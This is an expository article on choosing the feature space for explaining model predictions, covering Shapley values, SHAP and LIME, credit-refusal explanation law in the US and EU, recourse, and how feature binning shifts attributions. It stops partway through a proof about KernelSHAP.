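# Choosing the Features in Which a Model's Behaviour Is Explained

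## What is an explanation's feature space?

A machine-learning model computes an output, such as the price of a house or the probability of a disease, from a list of input values. An explanation of one output is usually a statement about features, such as that the area's high income raised the predicted price, or that a dark patch in the scan raised the probability of disease. The variables in such a statement make up the explanation's feature space. They can be the model's input variables, but people who build explanations often choose others.

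Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, which introduced a software library of the same name, imagine an estate agent reading two explanations of the same prediction by a model of Californian house prices. In the first, the agent reads that latitude and longitude pushed the prediction in opposite directions and that the block has a median income of 1.23. In the second, the agent reads that the block is near the bay in San Bruno, that its location raised the predicted price, and that its median income is $34,231. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the choice of representation determines which question an explanation can address, and they complain that researchers commonly adopt a representation from earlier work without examining it.

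### The model, the feature map and the way back

A model f takes d input features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns f(x), the predicted price or the score of one class. A feature map h turns the input into explanation features z = h(x) = (z₁, …, zₖ), and the explanation is a statement about these features. For the estate agent, h might map latitude 37.7 and longitude −122.5 to "Oceanview", a neighbourhood of San Francisco.

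Many methods find out what a feature contributes by altering it and running the model again. The model accepts only x, so altering z requires a reconstruction, a step that turns explanation features back into an input. For Oceanview, the reconstruction is not unique because many pairs of coordinates lie inside the neighbourhood. Whoever runs the method has to pick one pair or average over several.

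With images, designers get round this loss by a trick. An explainer can divide a photograph into segments and describe it by a string of ones and zeros, one digit per segment, where one means that the segment is present. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write the usual reconstruction as

x ⊙ B(z) + r ⊙ (1 − B(z)).

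Here B copies each digit to every pixel of its segment, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and r supplies a reference value wherever the digit is zero. Every intact photograph has the same string, all ones, so the string alone holds almost no information about the picture. The reconstruction still returns the right photograph because the explainer builds a new reconstruction function for each photograph and stores that photograph's pixels in it. Sokol and Flach therefore describe the map as one-to-one only within a single instance, and only for a fixed replacement colour.

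Papers use the letter h for maps in opposite directions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses it for the reconstruction, the function from simplified inputs to original ones. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) uses it for the map from inputs to features.

### Four spaces in one pipeline

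In real software, data pass through several formats, so the contrast between "the model's features" and "the user's features" is too coarse. Zytek and colleagues distinguish four formats and show how each represents the location of one block of houses.

| Feature space | Purpose of the format | Location of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Data as collected | Latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
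| Model-ready | What the model requires to predict | A true-or-false column for Oceanview, set to true |
| Algorithm-ready | What the explanation algorithm expects | Neighbourhood = Oceanview |
| Interpretable | What users find most useful or natural | Oceanview (San Francisco) |

The model-ready row uses one-hot encoding, which replaces a category with one true-or-false column for each possible value. Algorithms commonly test features by shuffling columns separately, which can then produce a block that lies in two neighbourhoods at once, or in none. *Pyreal* uses the algorithm-ready space to avoid such rows, letting the algorithm shuffle the category as a whole. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) instead joins the preprocessing step T and the learned model g into a single function g(T(x)) and runs the explainer on that, so that every perturbation happens before the encoding. The model's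 input features are therefore the original categories if one counts T as part of the model, and the one-hot columns otherwise.

The four spaces often overlap. Most explanation algorithms take model-ready data. The model in the housing example could also take latitude and longitude directly, if it predicts better that way, and the neighbourhood would then appear only in the explanation. For an engineer who wants to improve the model, the interpretable space may be the same as the model-ready one.

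An explanation computed in one feature space also needs translating into another. When contributions are additive, *Pyreal* sums those of the one-hot columns to get the contribution of the original categorical feature, leaves the contribution of a standardised number unchanged, and assigns zero to any feature the model never received. If a preprocessing step has merged several features into one, there may be no way to divide its contribution among them, and the software stops translating at that step.

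### Attributions and what they are measured against

The numbers in these explanations are attributions. An attribution φᵢ states how much feature i contributed to one prediction, and a contribution makes sense only against some alternative. The baseline x′ supplies it: a value that stands for the absence of a feature, such as zero, the average over the population or a blurred version of the image. Most methods aim at attributions that add up to the difference between the two outputs:

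φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

Many divisions satisfy this equation. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, selects one. Let N be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the output when only the features in the subset S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i, the change in output when i joins S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution over all orders. The formula works just as well for k explanation features, provided that a reconstruction gives v(S) a value.

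Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the model f(x) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) to show how much attributions depend on the baseline, even when the model, prediction and features stay the same. With a baseline of (0, 0), the first feature added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so each receives ½ when averaged over both orders. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ already has its value, so x₂ receives all the credit. To represent an absent feature, an analyst may substitute a fixed value, draw values from the data at large, or draw only values that fit the features still present. The last two methods give the same Shapley values when the features are statistically independent and different values otherwise.

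Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given mapping between simplified and original inputs, only the Shapley values meet three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature receives zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution rises or stays the same in every context. The theorem gives one set of attributions for each feature space but no reason to prefer one space to another, so *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) treats the size of an attribution as a statement about a representation as well as about a feature.

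LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), computes attributions differently, by perturbing one input and fitting a simple weighted linear model to the resulting predictions. How well the linear model fits affects the explanation's faithfulness, which Subhash, Chen and colleagues define in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) as its capability to capture the model's true decision-making process. Ribeiro and colleagues reason that only a complete description of the model could be faithful everywhere, so they settle for local faithfulness, meaning that an explanation should at least match the model's behaviour near the input in question.

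### How explanation features relate to input features

In the simplest case the two sets are identical and h(x) = x. Sokol and Flach note that tabular data often need no other mapping, since people can already understand the columns. A slightly different h selects some input features and drops the rest. The model still receives every column, so an analyst who tests a selection has to set the dropped features to baseline values before running the model.

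Grouping keeps all the inputs but treats several as one. Latitude and longitude become "location", and the pixels of one segment become "the dog's ear". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write this as h(x) = Ax, where A is a matrix of ones and zeros that marks which inputs belong to which group. Taken literally, the formula adds up the members of each group, which suits word counts better than coordinates. Adding a latitude of 37.7 to a longitude of −122.5 gives −84.8, which doesn't identify a location. LIME and similar methods avoid this problem by recording only whether each group is present.

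An invertible change of basis replaces the inputs with an equal number of new variables from which the inputs can be recovered exactly. For instance, a recording of a thousand time steps becomes a set of frequencies. *Explanation Space* (2024) uses its title phrase only for these one-to-one transforms. The model needs no retraining, because f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x))) for any such transform T. An engineer can therefore attach the inverse T⁻¹ in front of the model and attribute the output to T(x), as *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) proposed. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) later extended one attribution method, Integrated Gradients, to any invertible, differentiable transform.

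A change of basis loses no information, but it can greatly change an explanation. Gjølbye and colleagues consider two measurements, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is a signal and n is noise. The model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two measurements look equally important, although the second contains only noise. They use this example to warn against reading weights as importance. The features z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ describe the same model just as exactly, but with weights 1 and 0, so the noise no longer appears in the explanation.

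The remaining possibility is a representation that people define or a machine learns, such as neighbourhoods, medical signs or directions found by training. Here h may be a complicated function, and different inputs may share a description. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) sets a standard for harmless compression, which it calls a "lossless latent space". Such a space is smaller than the input but keeps the essential properties of each object. Neighbourhoods don't meet this standard if the model receives coordinates and its prediction varies from street to street within Oceanview.

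### Models that contain their own feature map

In everything so far, f came first and somebody chose h afterwards. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reverse the order and build h into the model. They start from linear regression, which they consider interpretable on three grounds: its inputs are anchored in observations, each coefficient gives a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up without mixing. They then let the coefficients vary with the input and put features h(x) in place of x:

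f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Each hᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present, and θᵢ(x) is that feature's relevance for this input. The list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)) is the explanation.

Their options for h include much of what is described above. It can aggregate subsets of the input, as in Ax, or apply extractors that experts designed in advance, such as image filters. It can also measure the distance from x to each typical example zᵢ in a set, hᵢ(x) = ‖x − zᵢ‖. Alternatively, a network can learn h under constraints meant to keep its features meaningful. Setting h(x) = x gives an explanation in the raw inputs.

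If a neural network computes θ(x) without restriction, the sum is no easier to understand than any other deep network, since the coefficients may jump between neighbouring inputs. The training procedure therefore penalises the gap between the actual gradient of f and the gradient that f would have if θ were constant. Where this works, the model behaves near each input like a linear model in h(x). When the network also learns h, a second penalty applies to the error a decoder makes in rebuilding x from h(x), which discourages features that discard relevant information. Reconstruction here checks h during training, whereas LIME needs it to run the model at all. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) applies the same sum to a system that learns how to allocate network capacity.

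Because the prediction is the sum, the explanation needs no separate approximation of the output. The difficulty is instead in interpreting h, since a learned feature's value of 0.8 is meaningless to a reader until someone has worked out what the feature responds to.

### Three meanings of "subspace"

Writers on explanation use "subspace" in different senses. Sometimes it means a subset of the input columns, such as latitude without longitude. In linear algebra it means the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions, which need not line up with any column. For example, the direction "north-east" combines latitude and longitude. An explanation in a linear subspace of the input space describes x by its projection onto a few such directions. A subset of columns is the special case in which every chosen direction lies along a single column.

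The word can also refer to a linear subspace of activation space, whose coordinates are values that a layer inside the network computes rather than measurements that someone took. For example, *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a projection P that removes the directions along which a language model's internal values z move when someone paraphrases a sentence, so that Pz stays the same across wordings but changes with the meaning. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats scores for input features and scores for internal components as solutions to the same mathematical problem. The two kinds of score still describe different objects, and a faithful account of one layer's activations does not establish how the inputs produced them.

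Unlike these, a grouping only gives a coarser description, with one number for "location" where there might have been two, and doesn't discard a column or single out a direction. Gjølbye and colleagues list image segments, low-rank projections and subsets of raw features together as possible outputs of h, which is mathematically correct. But the difference matters to a reader, since a feature can be missing from an explanation because somebody left it out, because a projection collapsed it, or because it is part of a group.

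### Reading, trusting and acting

A simple model can still have features that people find hard to read. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who used a risk score to screen reports of child abuse. The model was a linear regression, one of the most transparent kinds, on more than 400 features that people had designed by hand and named in ordinary language. Most of the confusion and distrust still came from the features, such as one that read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

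An explanation in a readable feature space can be unfaithful to f because the features cannot express what f computes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent segments can explain the label. More samples or a better estimator would not help, because the problem is in h.

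Features also differ in whether the user can act on them. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, contrasts a house seller who hopes to raise the value of her property with an estate agent who wants to know why the model disagrees with her own estimate. "Oceanview" may answer the agent's question, but neither it nor latitude helps the seller, who cannot move the house. For people in the seller's position, such as a loan applicant who receives a list of things to change, Subhash and colleagues add the condition that the list contain no false positives, so that acting on it does change the model's output. Whether a buyer would then pay more is a separate, causal question about the housing market. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions bear on such questions only under assumptions about how the data arose,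 which authors rarely state.

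## When should an explanation use the model's input features?

With the identity map, h(x) = x, the explanation names the variables that the model received. This map loses no information, so any error comes from the attribution method. Image segments, by contrast, cannot express the sepia tone of a photograph. The identity map also removes the need to choose how to reconstruct an input from the features, but changing one column at a time can still produce an impossible row, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

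Input features also make an explanation easy to check. If a lender tells an applicant that the model received an income of 4,000, she can compare the figure with her payslips and notice that a clerk dropped a zero. If the lender said only that her "financial stability" was low, she could not find the mistake without first learning how the lender calculated stability. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) lists such corrections among the purposes of the notices that American lenders send when they refuse credit. The notices are also meant to show whether a protected characteristic influenced the prediction and how people could get a better result in future.

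Using the model's own input features (the identity map) does not settle whether an explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The sufficiency test keeps only the features listed in the explanation and checks that the model's score barely falls. The comprehensiveness test deletes those features and checks that the score falls a lot. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. The explanation "bankruptcy" passes the sufficiency test because the bankruptcy alone produces the refusal, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the model would still refuse the applicant without it. Both tests use the model's own inputs, but one checks whether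 the bankruptcy was enough for the refusal and the other checks whether the refusal depended on it.

An explanation that uses the input features also takes those features for granted. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines a competent job candidate, Nora, whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Nora may want to know why the company represented her by these particular measurements when others might have led to a different result, and attributions over the existing features cannot explain that choice.

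### Few inputs, each with a meaning

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call raw inputs the natural basis for interpretation when the input has few dimensions and each feature means something by itself. Credit data often meet both conditions. The final model in *CredWise* (2026), a system for assessing credit risk, uses 18 features, few enough for a loan officer to read through. They include the monthly payment, the number of open credit accounts and the number of recent credit inquiries. However, one of them is the loan's sub-grade, which is already a rating, so an explanation that cites it leaves out how that rating was decided.

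Pixels fail the condition. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and learning that one of them contributed 0.002 to the label "dog" tells a person almost nothing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that explanations in pixels tend to be noisy and sensitive to invisible artefacts, are hard to analyse coherently, and can change under a simple transformation such as a constant shift. People also don't look at images pixel by pixel. A doctor who suspects a tumour looks at how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is, so these properties are natural units for the explanation.

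The identity map's advantages formally hold for pixels but are of little use. Anyone can check that the pixel in row 40, column 112 had a brightness of 0.7, but no doctor doubts that value and no patient would ask about it. A single pixel means little without its neighbours, and the same is true of a single reading in a sound recording or heart trace.

Text is an in-between case. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, notes that the inputs are usually words, sub-words or characters, and are often meaningful to people. The word "refund" can be a sensible reason for sending an email to the complaints department, but the fragment "ref" is a much worse reason and the letter "r" is useless. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) similarly states that the set of possible explanations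 generally depends on whether the inputs are "semantic features".

The common objection that people cannot read a model's inputs is therefore right about images and most signals, partly right about text, and weak for a short table with sensible column names. Tables can also be hard to read, as with the child-welfare model that had more than 400 columns, but renaming or removing columns may fix this without switching to another kind of feature.

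### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

Credit refusal is the strongest practical case for input features, because the data usually form such a table and the law requires lenders to give reasons. In the United States, this duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The regulation, quoted in BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action*, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

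The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, states in its official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and may not omit any that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose a principal reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that both the regulation's text and the legislation's purposes require faithful explanations.

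The rule does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

Lenders also have some freedom in how they select the reasons. Under the commentary, they can compare an applicant either with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants, and look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the group's average. The two comparisons can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant earns 10 points for length of residence and 20 for her level of debt. If applicants who just passed average 25 and 30 points, residence is her larger shortfall, at 15 points against 10. If all applicants average 18 and 34,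 debt is the larger, at 14 points against 8. A lender can lawfully use either comparison, and both require only features that the model scored.

The CFPB had also issued two circulars on the subject, but it withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list as of June 2026. Circular 2022-03 dealt with complex algorithms. Its central point, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, was that a lender cannot excuse a failure to comply by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the proper use of the sample forms that accompany the regulation.

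The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the circulars were right. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), in its summary of the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), points out that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once and did not question the content of any of them. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, an article by the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the agency as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", though the agency does not intend to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The regulation, its commentary and the duty to disclose the actual reasons all remain.

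### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law approaches this question through personal data. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right can apply to a company that only supplies the score. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), that scoring itself counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make a contract.

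Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she also needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. But it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of her personal data the company used "and how they have been used", as the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds. The Austrian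 court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

Another part of the same GDPR article, the right of access, lets people check the data itself, which supports their right to have errors corrected. Trade secrecy doesn't give companies a general excuse to withhold information. If a company considers the information a trade secret, it must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

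### Must the reasons be input features?

Neither legal system requires an explanation to use the exact columns that the model receives. The American commentary refers to factors, and its examples, "length of residence" and "age of automobile", are attributes of an application. If a lender's software splits length of residence into five true-or-false columns, the factor that the system scored is presumably still length of residence. The lender can translate the columns back into that factor, as long as each stated reason corresponds to something that the system scored.

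The American rule excludes some convenient explanations. An analyst might inspect several columns after a decision and summarise them as "unstable circumstances". On a plain reading of the commentary, that summary would not be an acceptable reason if the system never scored such a factor, and it would hardly be specific. The lender also cannot reuse reasons from an earlier stage. Credit bureaus supply scores with the key factors that lowered them, but under the commentary, passing on these factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal.

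The European judgment requires that the applicant be able to understand which personal data the company used. These data are facts about her, which are often also the variables in the model, but a lender may calculate a new variable from several facts. Neither text discusses calculated variables directly, but their wording suggests that the American one calls for the calculated variable and the European one for the facts behind it. Both systems require a reason to be traceable to the decision. Input features guarantee this, but other features might not.

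### Changes that would reverse a decision

The CJEU's suggestion to describe a variation that would have changed the result is a form of counterfactual explanation. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) defines these explanations as minimal changes to the input features that would alter the prediction, an approach it credits to Wachter and colleagues (2018). The applicant would learn from an attribution that her debts contributed −0.3 to her score, and from a counterfactual that the lender would have approved her if she had two loans instead of three.

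A counterfactual such as "if you were ten years younger" can be true without being useful. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) therefore distinguishes counterfactuals from recourse. A counterfactual for a refused applicant x⁻ is any input x⁺ with f(x⁺) = 1, the desired prediction. It is feasible if it keeps the immutable features fixed, changes the others only in permitted directions, and respects the causal links between them. A recourse is a feasible counterfactual that requires small changes to few features. Some writers use "counterfactual" and "recourse" interchangeably. The feasibility constraints are usually simple. For example, *ElliCE* (2026), a method for generating recourse, lets users fix demographic characteristics and historical records, and specify that a level of education cannot fall.

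American lenders typically fill their notices with the features that SHAP or LIME ranks highest. Cheon and colleagues tested how often these lists include a feature that the applicant could change to get approved. They define a feature's responsiveness score as the share of feasible changes to it that lead to approval. In their small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1, because finding one would always get her approved. Age scores 0, because she cannot change it.

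They then trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the top four features for every refused applicant. The table shows their logistic regression results as percentages of all refused applicants. A feature is "useful" if changing it alone could reverse the decision.

| Dataset | Had at least one useful feature | LIME listed one | SHAP listed one | SHAP listed one after removal of unchangeable features |
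|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (FICO) | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

Cheon and colleagues emphasise that 77.3% of the SHAP lists for the home equity data contained no useful feature. But no list of single features could have helped 59.0% of the refused applicants: 36.8% would have had to change two or more features together, and 22.2% could not have reversed the decision at all. Changing a single feature could have reversed the decision for the other 41.0%, but SHAP listed a useful feature for only 22.7% of refused applicants. For German Credit, it listed no useful feature for anyone. The figures come from simplified versions of the datasets with only the most obvious constraints, and real applicants would probably have fewer options.

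All these lists used the model's input features, so a better feature space alone would not have fixed them. SHAP measures how much a feature contributed relative to a baseline, but the applicant needs to know what changes would take her across the threshold. A feature can contribute a lot even if changing it would not take her across.

Even a useful feature can mislead if the notice only names it, as Regulation B permits. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with continuous values, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of her available credit. Their model would have approved her at 66%, rejected her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and, with nothing else changed, would have needed to earn at least 581 *less* to be approved. An explanation that gave the direction and size of the change needed for approval would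 at least have exposed the model's odd behaviour.

### A debt ratio and the two numbers behind it

So far, the applicant could change the feature that the model receives. Suppose instead that a lender's model receives only the ratio of debt to income and approves anyone whose ratio is 0.4 or below. An applicant owes 20,000 and earns 40,000 a year, so her ratio is 0.5 and the model rejects her.

In the model's input features there is one counterfactual: lower the ratio from 0.5 to 0.4. It is correct, minimal and impossible to carry out as stated, because nobody pays off a ratio. The original data show two changes that would do it. She can repay 4,000, which gives 16,000/40,000 = 0.4, or earn 10,000 more, which gives 20,000/50,000 = 0.4. She can also combine them. If she repays a and earns b more, the model approves her whenever

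(20,000 − a) / (40,000 + b) ≤ 0.4, which is the same as a + 0.4b ≥ 4,000.

Repaying 2,000 and earning 5,000 more would therefore be enough. Although this is the smaller sum, an applicant with no savings and the offer of a better job might find it easier to earn the 10,000.

Even when an explanation uses the original data, it has to answer the right question. Suppose that the lender compares the applicant with a typical successful one, who owes 16,000 and earns 50,000, a ratio of 0.32. The Shapley values divide the difference of 0.18 equally, 0.09 to debt and 0.09 to income. These equal shares do not show that, to be approved, she would need to cut her debt by 4,000 or raise her income by 10,000.

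She also can't always change her debt or her income without changing the other. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose predictions influence the people they describe, notes that people change their features through actions, and that one action may affect several features. If the better job requires a car and she borrows 5,000 to buy it, she will owe 25,000 and earn 50,000, so her ratio will still be 0.5. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports that recommendations are suboptimal in cost and validity when they assume features can be changed independently, and argues for a causal model of how the features affect one another. It says that counterfactual explanations without such a model are useful mainly for auditing and debugging.

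Calculated inputs also weaken the earlier argument about errors. If the lender's records still include a loan of 4,000 that she has already repaid, a notice that gives only the ratio of 0.5 doesn't show whether the debt or the income is wrong. She can find the error only if she sees the original data.

The ratio remains the better feature for someone who wants to understand the model, such as an auditor. The model treats a person who owes 20,000 and earns 50,000 exactly like one who owes 200,000 and earns 500,000. This is obvious from the ratio but hard to see from separate attributions for debt and income. For the applicant, the lender can treat the division as part of the function to be explained, search for changes in debt and income that would lead to approval, and report the ratio and both amounts in one sentence: "Your debt-to-income ratio was 0.5 (debt 20,000, income 40,000), and we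 approve applications at 0.4 or below." This tells her which factor the system scored and which personal data it was computed from, and she can check the debt and income figures against her own papers.

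## Does the encoding of a feature change its explanation?

A single fact can reach a model in several forms. A lender can supply age as a number of years, as a band such as "30 to 39", or as a row of true-or-false columns, one per band. Whichever form the lender picks becomes "the input feature". *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* points out that people usually make this choice for reasons unrelated to explanation and rarely record it alongside the explanations it affects.

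Re-encoding a feature does not always change its explanation. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove that Shapley values stay the same when an analyst re-encodes each feature with a smooth, reversible function and adjusts the model to compute the same output. For example, age in months gets the same attribution as age in years if the model first divides by 12. The result does not cover a new model trained on the re-encoded data, which may make different predictions.

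It does not cover binning either. Binning sorts values into ranges and replaces each value with a label or a typical value for its range, so nobody can recover the exact age.

### An applicant aged 30

Suppose a credit score adds one point per year of age to the points for other features. An analyst explains the score of a 30-year-old applicant against four background people aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. Because the points for age do not depend on anything else, the applicant's Shapley value for age is her age minus the background average, or 30 − 40 = −10.

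The analyst now replaces every age below 50 with the median of those ages, which is 40. The applicant's age becomes 40, and the background ages become 40, 40, 50 and 40, which average 42.5. Her Shapley value for age is therefore 40 − 42.5 = −2.5. If her income contributed −5 both before and after the replacement, age would fall from first place to second. Her score also rises by 10 points, because the formula receives 40 instead of 30.

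*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four ages in a story about a lender who has wrongly refused the 30-year-old. The lender fears a lawsuit, sees that age ranks high in the explanation, and tries coarser age bands until age ranks lower.

### Large changes in rank

To test how much this matters in real data, Hwang and colleagues used two datasets from the American Community Survey, both covering Virginia in 2018. One has 46,144 people and eight features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features, and the task is to predict who has public health insurance. They used XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and binned age both into ranges of equal width and into ranges that hold about equal numbers of people.

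In one illustration, age was the most important feature in the explanation for one person when the explainer received exact ages. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width and used the median age in each, without changing the model, age ranked fifth.

In broader experiments, with a new model trained for each encoding, age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's feature rankings. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. Finer bins generally made age more important.

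Part of that effect reflects a real change in the model. A model trained on two age bands cannot use age to distinguish a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old in the same band, so age affects its predictions less. The lower attribution may correctly describe a different model, and these experiments alone do not show that SHAP's attributions are wrong.

Race raises a similar problem, because every dataset that includes it reflects someone's choice of categories. The survey data have eight, and analysts often merge the small ones into "other". Hwang and colleagues started with four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) and then merged them into two or three. Encoding race as one group versus everyone else always lowered its average attribution. With White versus the rest, the average fell only slightly, but race was the top feature for far fewer people. With Asian versus the rest, both the average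 and the number of people for whom race was the top feature fell considerably. But among the few people for whom it was still the top feature, its average attribution was higher than before, and an auditor who looked only at the overall average would miss them.

The researchers then tested whether a hypothetical company could deliberately hide its model's use of a protected feature from an auditor who receives the model and the processed data but cannot see the earlier steps. The company could often choose groupings that made age or race look much less important, without retraining the model, while most explanations still pointed to the original decision.

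### Large changes in size, small changes in rank

Explanations can also change when the encoding stays the same. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, normally tests only a sample of the possible feature subsets, and LIME perturbs its inputs at random. Two runs on the same input therefore give slightly different numbers. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Parv Patel measured this variation and used it as a noise floor, a reference level for judging the effect of binning.

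Patel trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on a 1994 census extract to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. He then froze the model and explained its predictions for 120 people. He binned age in six ways, with 3, 5 or 10 bins of either equal width or equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. The first two columns of figures in the table give the median change in the attribution for age, divided by the same method's noise floor. The last column gives the number of people whose predicted class stayed the same but whose SHAP attribution for age changed by more than the 95th percentile of changes between repeated runs.

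| Bins for age | SHAP change ÷ noise | LIME change ÷ noise | Predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.43 | 3.23 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.06 | 0.59 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.43 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.02 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.89 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.38 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

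Binning changed SHAP explanations by more than the noise floor in all six conditions, but it did so for LIME only in the two conditions with three bins. A LIME ratio below 1 means that someone comparing two single LIME runs could not tell the effect of binning from ordinary variation. Binning may still have had an effect, because Patel compared binned and unbinned explanations that shared the same random draws, whereas the noise floor comes from runs with different draws.

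Binning age hardly changed the feature rankings. In every condition, the median person kept the same top three features, and the median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979, where 1 means an identical order. With three bins of equal width, age's own rank under SHAP changed for 80% of people, but usually not by much.

LIME's smaller response is not a good reason to prefer it. Patel offers several possible reasons for the smaller response but could not separate their effects. LIME's noise may hide a real effect. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so they have to absorb any change in the prediction, whereas LIME's linear model can absorb it in the constant term. LIME may also smooth over the steps that binning creates. In the credit example, the score originally rises by one point per year, but after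 binning it is flat for everyone under 50. LIME then fits a flat line to ages close to 30, but an upward-sloping line to a wider range that includes people over 50.

### Binning explains a different input

Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, the explanation was not the only thing that changed, even though both Patel and Hwang's team describe experiments with a fixed model.

KernelSHAP tests a set of features S by building mixed rows. Each row takes the features in S from the person in question, x, and the rest from a background person, b. Let q be the function that bins age and leaves everything else alone. The age in a mixed row comes either from x or from b, so it makes no difference whether the analyst bins it before or after the mixing:

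q(mix(x, b, S)) = mix(q(x), q(b), S).

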